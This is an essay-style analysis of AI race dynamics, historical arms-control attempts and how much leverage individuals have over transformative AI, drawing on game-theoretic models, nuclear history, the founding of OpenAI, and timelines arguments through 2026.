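More knowledge usually makes disaster more likely. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Adding teams also usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

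We can use Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions to calculate what one team could achieve by being more careful than the rest, which they do not consider. If five teams know nobody's capability, and μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. If one of them switches to complete safety and the others don't react, its chance of winning falls from 20% to less than 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster stays at about 80%, though it would fall to zero if all five switched.

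The careful team can do more if its rivals know about the change and believe it. The other four then compete almost entirely with each other, and the chance of disaster falls to about 75%. With only two teams, a rival that knows the other will take every precaution can raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. If the rival doesn't know, the chance falls only to 44%. A promise that rivals believe can therefore reduce the risk far more than the same caution in private, provided that there are few rivals and no newcomer takes the careful team's place in the race.

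The model leaves out a lot. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Two developers who were publicly tied, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly are, would then take no precautions. But both companies test their models before release, so they must have other reasons for care, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested that a team may also need some kinds of safety for its AI to work at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

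The model is more useful for comparing ways to influence a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of AI research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. In the example with five teams, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Someone who finds a way to make AI safer that developers can use without falling behind in the race could have a similar effect on all of them at once.

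### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes a similar pressure over much longer periods in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians and sociologists have long disagreed about whether technology shapes society or people shape technology. Dafoe thinks both can be right, depending mostly on the scale studied. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year will see people making choices they could have made differently, but over centuries and whole continents, the same few kinds of technology tend to prevail.

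He calls his explanation military–economic adaptationism. States and companies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that gain wealth or military power this way expand, and the others copy them, weaken or disappear. This can happen without anyone wanting the outcome. For example, a ruler may hate what railways and factories do to her country but still build them because her neighbours have.

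Japan's history shows how a state behaves with and without pressure from rivals. In the 17th century the Tokugawa shoguns ended a long period of civil war, restricted foreign contact and tightly controlled gunmaking. Firearms changed little for two centuries, which did Japan very little harm because nobody was attacking it. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded that it open its ports. Within a few decades a new government had built railways, a modern army and a steel industry.

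Selection of this kind requires rivals who can reach each other, a technology that gives its users a large advantage, and enough time for the advantage to take effect. All three conditions probably hold for AI companies, whose customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon. But nobody is likely to conquer a country because it adopted a new model six months late. Governments have more room to hold back than companies do, unless being first with AI would bring a sudden and permanent military advantage.

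Even intense competition leaves people free to choose between options that compete equally well. If an AI that reports its own mistakes is as profitable as one that hides them, competitive pressure will not decide which one companies build, so people can influence that choice without having to overcome that pressure.

### Whether states have to race

People who argue for a national race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing a mistake, even for a state that cares only about its own survival.

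They identify three dangers. First, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose the race might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. Second, a state that finished the project might lose control of a system that was, by assumption, stronger than any army. A military advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave engineers little time to work out how to control it. Third, if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, and could end the democracy that the state had raced to defend.

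Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did.

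Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Inspectors would not have to be nearly perfect to give each side that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of p, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

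The argument therefore depends on how leaders value winning. Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that wants to survive, but its leaders may want something else. A president who expected to control the superintelligence might consider the concentration of power a benefit. Leaders may also think AI is easier to control than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

The two authors accept that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But they also think an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. In late 2026 this distinction looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence are getting there by improving the products they already sell, in data centres that also serve their customers.

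If the race is a trust dilemma, people can start it by persuading each other that it has already begun. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation look naive. With the payoffs above, a speech that lowered p from 15% to 5% would change a state's decision.

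AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission's top recommendation was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The EA Forum post *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes Donald Trump as saying that "America is going to win it". Mistaken beliefs about a rival have driven earlier races. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, but the United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

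Katja Grace makes a broader case for restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that people have delayed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and some genetic engineering. By her account, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also points out that nobody gains by building the first superintelligence if it would kill its makers along with everyone else.

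Her list refutes the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but countries that banned cloning did not expect rivals to overpower them with clones. Biological weapons are a closer comparison with AI. Most states gave them up under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran the largest programme in history. Restraint is hardest when cheating would bring a large advantage and nobody can detect it.

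### Szilard's secret and the Baruch Plan

Early in the history of nuclear weapons, a private scientist and a government each made a serious attempt to escape a race. Leo Szilard had understood since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. In early 1939, soon after German chemists had discovered fission, he asked the few teams working on it outside Germany to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because American journalists already knew about related work.

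Joliot-Curie's reply was a version of the replacement argument, and his decision helped make it true. In April his team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German war office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Szilard needed every team to agree, so one refusal defeated him. If each of three teams has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is about a 51% chance that all three do. With ten teams, the chance is about 11%.

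Szilard was more successful in keeping results secret in 1940, when the war had made secrecy easier to defend. Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake delayed the project. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in 1942 wrote to Stalin urging him to start a project.

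Szilard had leverage, since he changed what a rival state could learn without holding any official position. But he couldn't stop the race, and in 1939 he helped start the American side of it by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt.

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US government's plan for controlling them to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

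In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons for AI from this period. They find that radical proposals for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, though the support may be shallow or cynical. Technical experts mattered, but they needed political skill. The public could push leaders towards cooperation, but it was often poorly informed and easy to manipulate.

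The failure fits a trust dilemma, in which neither side would go first, but it could equally have been a prisoner's dilemma, because Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 and may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered. Later events give some support to the trust dilemma. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles, which each could by then count from space without letting the other's inspectors in. Better verification made cooperation possible, but only after a race of more than twenty years. A delay like that would be far too long if AI develops as fast as many people now expect.

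### Talks and evaluators in 2026

Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI has so far produced mainly statements. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

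The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported the claim in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), but no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has announced that it will delay or cancel anything as a result.

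Statements can still matter if Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs. A state that would prefer to hold back has a reason to say so, and the other side may believe it. But a state that intended to race could say the same thing without giving anything up. The incident channel would be better evidence of cooperation if either government used it to report an embarrassing failure of its own systems.

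Besides making statements, AI companies have given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

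The companies have changed their conduct by letting outsiders see things they used to keep to themselves. This is weaker evidence that anyone can slow the race. Giving a few people access slows a company very little, so competition was never much of an obstacle to it. OpenAI probably began negotiating with the four organisations before Anthropic's announcement, since a month is a short time to reach agreement with that many, so its own announcement may not have been a response.

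Evaluators could also help a company convince its rivals that it is being careful, because an independent report is more believable than the company's own promise. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful team achieves much more if its rivals believe it is being careful. But the same report might also show rivals how far ahead the company is, which usually increases the risk in that model. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing what precautions a company takes but not what its models can do.

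### Heads of state, employees and the public

A race may reduce the influence of most people and greatly increase that of a few. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest models, and a small number of people control each company. These people could achieve a lot if they acted together, but each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. If the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped, the time gained would depend on the third developer, and if all the leading American companies stopped, it would depend on China.

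A head of state is in a better position than any single developer. She can bind every developer in her country by law, so a company that slows down need not fear losing its place to a domestic rival. She can also negotiate with the only other government whose companies are close behind. The presidents of the United States and China therefore probably have more leverage over the race than anyone else. But each depends on the other's response, and they may still fail, as the Baruch Plan did.

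An employee of an AI company usually has much less influence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building one. The work continued without him, and the first test took place the following July. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company today can expect her employer to replace her, unless she has a rare skill.

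Employees have more influence when they act together or know something that outsiders don't. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them, and they used it to keep the company going. Employees who wanted to slow the race would find it harder to apply such pressure, since rivals would welcome a strike. An employee can also reveal that her company has broken a safety promise, and colleagues who take over her work cannot undo the disclosure.

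Members of the public can affect the race mainly by changing what governments are willing to do. Each person's share of that influence is tiny, but the stakes may be large enough to make up for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign by 100,000 people raises the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point, and that the agreement would lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by five percentage points. The campaign then prevents four million deaths in expectation, or 40 per participant. This result depends on the campaign's effect on the chance of an agreement and the agreement's effect on the risk, and participants have no reliable way to measure either.

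## Whether people now know enough to use their influence

A campaigner who can influence a government also needs to know what to ask it to do. If the AI treaty she wants would slow careful developers but not reckless ones, getting it would make things worse. Her leverage is the good she can expect to do, so it depends on both how much her choice changes and how likely she is to choose well. MacAskill's hunter-gatherer did not know that she could shape the future. Many people today believe they might be able to shape it through AI, but they disagree about which actions would help and which would do harm.

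### What better knowledge is worth

MacAskill uses a standard method to value knowledge. A piece of information is worth the expected value of the best decision someone could make with it, minus the expected value of the best decision they could make without it. By this method, the donor with a 60% chance of choosing rightly should pay up to 0.2 units for evidence that would raise it to 80%. She should also pay up to 0.2 units to pass her money to a successor with an 80% chance.

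Passing the money on might risk losing it to theft, war or a change in the law. She should still pass it on if the risk is below 25%, since a 25% risk would reduce 0.8 to 0.6.

In this example a wrong decision only wastes the money, but MacAskill also warns that if we are morally mistaken enough, even our best-intended efforts could do harm. Suppose a wrong decision destroys 1 unit of value. A 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 units, and an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 units. The better-informed person can now expect to do three times as much good, so the donor should pass the money on unless the risk of losing it is more than two-thirds. If the donor's own chance of being right is 50%, she can expect to do no good by acting, no matter how much depends on her decision.

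Good opportunities can be very hard to recognise in advance. MacAskill thinks that money spent on eradicating smallpox in the 1970s did enormous good, but doubts that donors at the time could have known it would. Many other aid projects failed, and people couldn't reliably tell which would succeed. He lists gaps in today's knowledge that could matter as much: how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how well civilisation would recover from a disaster, and how to make good forecasts more than a few years ahead.

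### Predicting effects in a period of rapid change

Knowledge goes out of date faster when technology changes quickly. MacAskill therefore thinks fast growth can lower leverage, because long-term plans come to depend on inventions that nobody can predict.

By contrast, Karnofsky thinks effects are easier to predict close to the transition, as he writes in a footnote to *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. A point MacAskill makes about AI safety supports this view. The success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, became clear only in the decade or so before he wrote, and researchers learned much more from it about what form safety work should take. Someone trying to make AI safe in 1970 would probably have prepared for a very different kind of machine.

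The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because both fast change and a long delay can make a plan fail. Suppose the chance each year that an unexpected development makes a plan useless is 2% in a slow-moving period and 20% in a fast-moving one. A 30-year plan has a 55% chance of staying useful in the slow period and about a 0.1% chance in the fast one. But if the transition is only three years away, a plan aimed at it has a 51% chance of staying useful even in the fast period. Under these assumptions, someone acting three years before the transition in a fast period can predict the effects of their actions about as well as someone acting 30 years before it in a slow one.

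Rapid change is therefore worst for slow projects, such as endowing a university department or changing what children learn at school. Being close in time to the transition helps most with quick projects, such as developing a safety test for models that companies will release next year. Karnofsky's claim is also more plausible if we already know roughly what kind of AI will bring about the transition and who will build it.

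His claim also depends on what happens afterwards. If the transition locks in a set of institutions, someone who can predict her effect on them can predict much of her effect on the long-run future. But if rapid change continues for another century, the test that worked well in its first year may have no lasting effect, or a bad one, even though she was close to the transition.

### Noise and cluelessness

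Every action has effects that nobody can predict. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. The helper and the woman then make the rest of their journeys home at slightly different times, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. That child's life and all its consequences follow from the decision to help.

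Greaves shows that these effects probably won't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or remove 1 unit of value, some will offset others, but the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. If helping the woman was worth 1 unit, the side effects will almost certainly matter more than the help.

The unpredictable effects still give us no reason to leave her at the kerb. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. We should think the two equally likely, so although the effects don't cancel out in reality, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and doesn't think it should trouble anyone deciding what to do.

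She is much more worried about what she calls "complex" cluelessness. This occurs when we have some reason to think an action's wider effects will be substantially better than the alternative's, some reason to think they will be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand care from their own governments. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

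Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, the case for acting on our best guesses is even weaker. But the two examples do call for different responses, because more research wouldn't help us decide whether to assist the old woman, while it might help a great deal in deciding whether to buy bednets.

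AI policy is a good example of complex cluelessness. Karnofsky describes two views of it in his Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?* On the "caution" view, the main danger is that people will build advanced AI too hastily, so countries should cooperate and slow down. On the "competition" view, who builds it first matters most, so people should help the best country or company to win. Speeding up an American laboratory is valuable on the competition view and harmful on the caution view.

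Which view is better depends a lot on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and specialists disagree widely about this. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Some put the chance that AI pursuing unintended goals would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

Suppose a donor could fund a project that will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If she thinks the chance of good is 55%, the project's expected value is 10 units. The time is pivotal, because her choice makes an enormous difference, but her leverage is only a tenth of what it would be if she were sure the project would do good. If she could learn for certain from a study which way the project would go, she would fund it only if it helped. Her expected value would then be 55 units, so the study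 is worth up to 45, over four times the value of funding the project without it.

Greaves considers the possibility that the donor shouldn't settle on a single figure such as 55%. If the evidence supports anything from 40% to 70%, perhaps her probability should be that whole range. The project's expected value then runs from −20 to 40. Neither funding the project nor declining is better across that whole range, so a permissive rule allows either choice and a strict rule makes both wrong. She also can't say whether she should save the money for a successor who could do 15 units of good with it, since 15 lies between −20 and 40.

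Leverage would then have no single value, and it might make no sense to ask whether it is higher now than in 2100. Greaves allows that it may be correct for the donor simply to pick the most reasonable probability she can and act on it. This seems the better approach for someone who has to decide, because she must do something with the money even if she refuses to choose a number. But she should expect her number to be fragile and be willing to spend a lot to improve it.

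### The record of early work on AI risk

Early work on AI risk offers a test of how well people can predict their influence. MacAskill, a philosopher whose job was to think about how to do good, sat in on the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrongly expected the ideas to have little effect. He told 80,000 Hours that most people who now use them don't know where they came from. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) credits the book, more than any other, with turning worries about AI safety from "silly" into "serious".

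The work also affected who built AI. In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In part 2, he wrote that working out what to do about the threat was very hard, "and the more one thinks about it the less possible it seems".

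In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and they founded OpenAI with several others that December.

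Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google's co-founder Larry Page had dismissed his worries about AI and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. He said this was why OpenAI existed (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Presenting the founding as an act of conscience helped Musk's case, so the emails, which nobody wrote for a jury, are better evidence. They suggest that worry about AI was a real motive, but they don't show whether Altman would have started an AI company without it.

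The founders did try to act on the worry. According to emails published by OpenAI (2024), Altman planned in November 2015 to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. By July 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever was listing four things the organisation needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, more than eight times as many chips, more than twice as many staff within eighteen months or so, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None was a safety measure. The list shows how quickly the plan had come to depend on staying ahead of competitors, though it doesn't show that Sutskever had stopped caring about safety, since he was writing about the business side.

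OpenAI's founders then split over fears that the wrong person would control AI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, but they also worried that Musk's terms would let *him* become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. TechRadar reports that the judge in the 2026 trial called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, also began with concerns about safety, and it and OpenAI now lead the AI race.

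Yudkowsky's case is more striking, since he wants nobody to build superintelligence. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Big Think reports that Yudkowsky has described the day OpenAI launched as the day he realised that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". If all of this is right, he had enormous influence, and by his own standards much of it did harm.

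People can reasonably disagree about whether founding OpenAI did harm. Without OpenAI, Google might have developed AI more slowly and with less pressure to release it. Or Google might have raced against companies that had never taken the danger seriously, with no rival founded on the idea that AI could kill everyone. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the answer depends partly on whether caution or competition is the better guide for developing AI.

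People partly foresaw the problem. Bostrom co-wrote the 2013 model of an AI race in which adding another team usually makes disaster more likely. Anyone who had read it had a reason to worry about founding another laboratory two years later. But they couldn't have learned from it whether a book about the danger would persuade its readers to stay out of the race or to enter it. Karnofsky later suggested why they might enter. He expected people to prefer the competition view because helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing a disaster in which nobody wins, and often pays better.

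The record is good evidence that a few writers could influence the people who went on to build AI, but poor evidence that they could predict whether this would help. Leverage requires some ability to predict that. A single case can't settle how well people predict the effects of their influence in general, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. But anyone who cites *Superintelligence* as proof of how much good early work can do has to count OpenAI among the book's possible effects and say whether that was a benefit.

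### What to do when the stakes are high and the answer is unclear

In 2014 Karnofsky said that he could see a way of doing a lot of good in Africa but no way of doing good by influencing the far future. He later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*) that he had changed his mind, partly because he had learned what research might reduce the risk and partly because deep learning had made that risk easier to think about concretely. He still thought most claims about the far future were too unreliable to act on. He said his job was to find ten things to do and let nine "fail embarrassingly" in the hope that the tenth would make up for the rest.

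That approach works well if the failures do no harm. If one project in ten does 100 units of good and the others do nothing, the average is 10. If three of the nine failures each do 40 units of harm, the average is −2. A grant-maker in global health can usually assume that a failed project only wastes money, but someone funding work on AI can't. One example, from the same interview's programme notes, is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, whose overall effect people still dispute.

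*Call to vigilance*, the last post in Karnofsky's series, gives his advice to people in this position. He writes that he feels "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and he can't offer the usual list of actions because it is unclear which would help. He suggests that readers learn about AI, policy and national security, move their careers towards work that may become relevant, and get to know others who share their concerns.

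He also recommended the robustly good actions listed in his previous post, which include research on making AI safe, research on the strategic questions themselves, helping governments become more thoughtful and inclusive, and spreading ideas about the risks. But he warned that there was no easy way to use money, and that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would not let everyone relax. This is a considerable concession about the leverage of an ordinary donor in 2021, given that he thinks this may be the most important century ever.

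Some items on Karnofsky's list are riskier than they look. Better methods for controlling AI can also make it more useful to customers, which attracts investment and speeds up the race. Another item, spreading ideas about AI risk, is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky did. Karnofsky also wants to reach people who care about the whole world rather than about money or their own country, but OpenAI's founders said they wanted the technology to belong to the world too. Research on what would help is probably the safest choice, since it can show a plan is bad before anyone carries it out.

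One objection to the advice is that it amounts to waiting. If this is the crucial period, people who spend it reading and changing jobs may still be preparing when it ends. Preparing is also comfortable, because it is hard to show that someone who is still getting ready has made a mistake.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much people will learn and how long the opportunity will last. The donor whose project has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise does 100 units of harm, can expect to do 10 units of good if she acts now. If she prepares until she has an 80% chance of choosing correctly, she can expect to do 60, provided she can still act. Preparing is better if the chance that she can still act is more than one in six. If preparing would only raise her chance of choosing correctly to 57%, she could expect to do 14 units of good by acting later, and the chance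 that she can still act would have to be more than 71%.

So preparation is worth a lot to someone who is learning quickly but very little otherwise. A civil servant who moves to a department that regulates AI will see which rules companies obey and be in a position to write the next ones. Another person might follow AI news every day for five years and get no better at judging what would help. People can check whether they are learning quickly by writing down what they would need to learn before they acted, and by what date. If they can't think of anything, the objection applies to them.

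## Whether AI arriving sooner gives people now more influence

How long someone can spend preparing for transformative AI depends on when it arrives. People who expect it soon often believe that an early arrival would also give them more influence, because few others would have time to get involved. To test this belief, we should compare the same person, with today's skills, savings and contacts, across several possible worlds that differ only in when AI arrives.

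### Why dates and leverage need separate estimates

The expected good a plan does is the probability of each arrival date multiplied by the good the plan would do if AI arrived then, added up over all the dates:

expected good = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose an engineer is choosing between two projects. A quick safety test would do 10 units of good if AI arrives in 2027 and 1 unit if it arrives in 2035. A new research group would do nothing by 2027 but 6 units of good by 2035. If she gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 an 80% chance, the test is worth 2.8 units and the group 4.8. If she instead gives 2027 a 40% chance and 2035 a 60% chance, the test is worth 4.6 and the group 3.6. She should then work on the test, even though she still thinks AI will probably arrive in 2035.

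A person's high leverage in 2027 is not evidence that AI will arrive then, so she has to estimate her leverage and the arrival date separately. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to the dates on which they could achieve the most.

### The case that early arrival gives people more leverage

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that people have more leverage if it happens early.

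One of his reasons is that if the transition comes soon, governments and charities will have had little time to work on it, so each person already doing so matters more. The argument goes back at least to *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which recommends that people prefer working on risks that might come early, other things being equal, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on the later risks. It argues that people may therefore be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely.

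The effect could be large. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, or growth of 40% a year. At that rate the field would be nearly 15 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of the field achieves the same amount, one more person would achieve nearly 15 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. Growth that fast seldom lasts, and slower growth would make the ratio much smaller, about six at 25% a year and about two at 10%.

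Greenblatt also thinks people can target their efforts better if the transition comes early. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, today's leading companies will probably have done it with methods similar to today's, under governments already in office. Researchers can therefore test their ideas on very similar models, and campaigners know which officials to approach. He also expects people to make fewer mistakes because they think more clearly about a concrete, immediate problem.

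His remaining reason is that worlds where AI arrives early are more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival contributes 4. Someone who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe would have good reason to concentrate on early arrival, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

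However, more risk raises leverage only up to a point, because on the logistic curve extra work achieves little once catastrophe is nearly certain. Delaney therefore lists this consideration on both sides. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall should worry most about AI arriving early, where most of the danger lies, while those who think catastrophe is very likely may do better to work on scenarios where AI arrives late, when humanity has a reasonable chance.

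Greenblatt adds that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Someone who prepares for AI to arrive in 2027 can change her plans in 2028 if it hasn't. But she can't recover the years she might have spent building an organisation, and a movement that needs ten years to grow has to start that long before it is needed.

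*Timelines to what?*, an EA Forum post by tlevin (2026), shows how much these arguments can matter for a career. A person could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and no more effective after that. tlevin assumes that 15% of the important decisions about AI come before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. If her leverage over them were the same throughout, studying would lose her 15 units of good and gain her 18 (40% of 45), so she should take the degree.

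*Timelines to what?* then assumes, partly because of Greenblatt's arguments, that she would have three times as much leverage before 2029. She would then lose 45 units by doing the degree and still gain only 18, so she should take the job. Any multiplier above 1.2 would change the answer from the degree to the job. The multiplier of three comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits it could be completely wrong. Still, the example shows that a modest difference in leverage can change a decision even if the forecast stays the same.

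### What a world without an AI takeover is worth

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor had questioned much of this case two months before Greenblatt wrote his comment. Their January 2026 research note for Forethought compares three scenarios, which differ in when AI fully automates AI research and development:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies has very probably done it. Most governments and industries still make limited use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. People who work on AI safety have more money than they can usefully spend in the time left.
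- By the end of 2035, an American developer is still the likeliest to be first, but a Chinese one could be, especially if China makes its own advanced chips. Society has had years to get used to AI at today's level. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had nearly twenty more years to learn and save, although the field may be crowded, or the important work may be happening in China.

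In all three scenarios, people could improve the long-run future either by making an AI takeover less likely or by making the future better if no takeover happens. Let P be the probability of avoiding a takeover and V the expected value of the future if people avoid one. MacAskill and Taylor count a future after a takeover as 0 and the best achievable future as 1, so the expected value overall is P × V. If someone changes one of these and leaves the other alone, her work adds:

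- ΔP × V, if she raises the chance of avoiding takeover by ΔP
- P × ΔV, if she raises the value of a future without takeover by ΔV

For example, suppose P is 0.6 and V is 0.2. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Raising V by 0.01 adds 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006. People who argue that early arrival gives them more leverage are usually thinking of ΔP. MacAskill and Taylor point out that V may also differ between the scenarios. If people prevent a takeover in 2027 and a dictator then uses obedient AI to seize the world, preventing the takeover achieved much less than it seemed to.

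To estimate V, they each guessed how likely people were to avoid four other failures, assuming no AI takeover. For each probability in the table, they also assumed that people had avoided the failures in the rows above it.

| What has to go right | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
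| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
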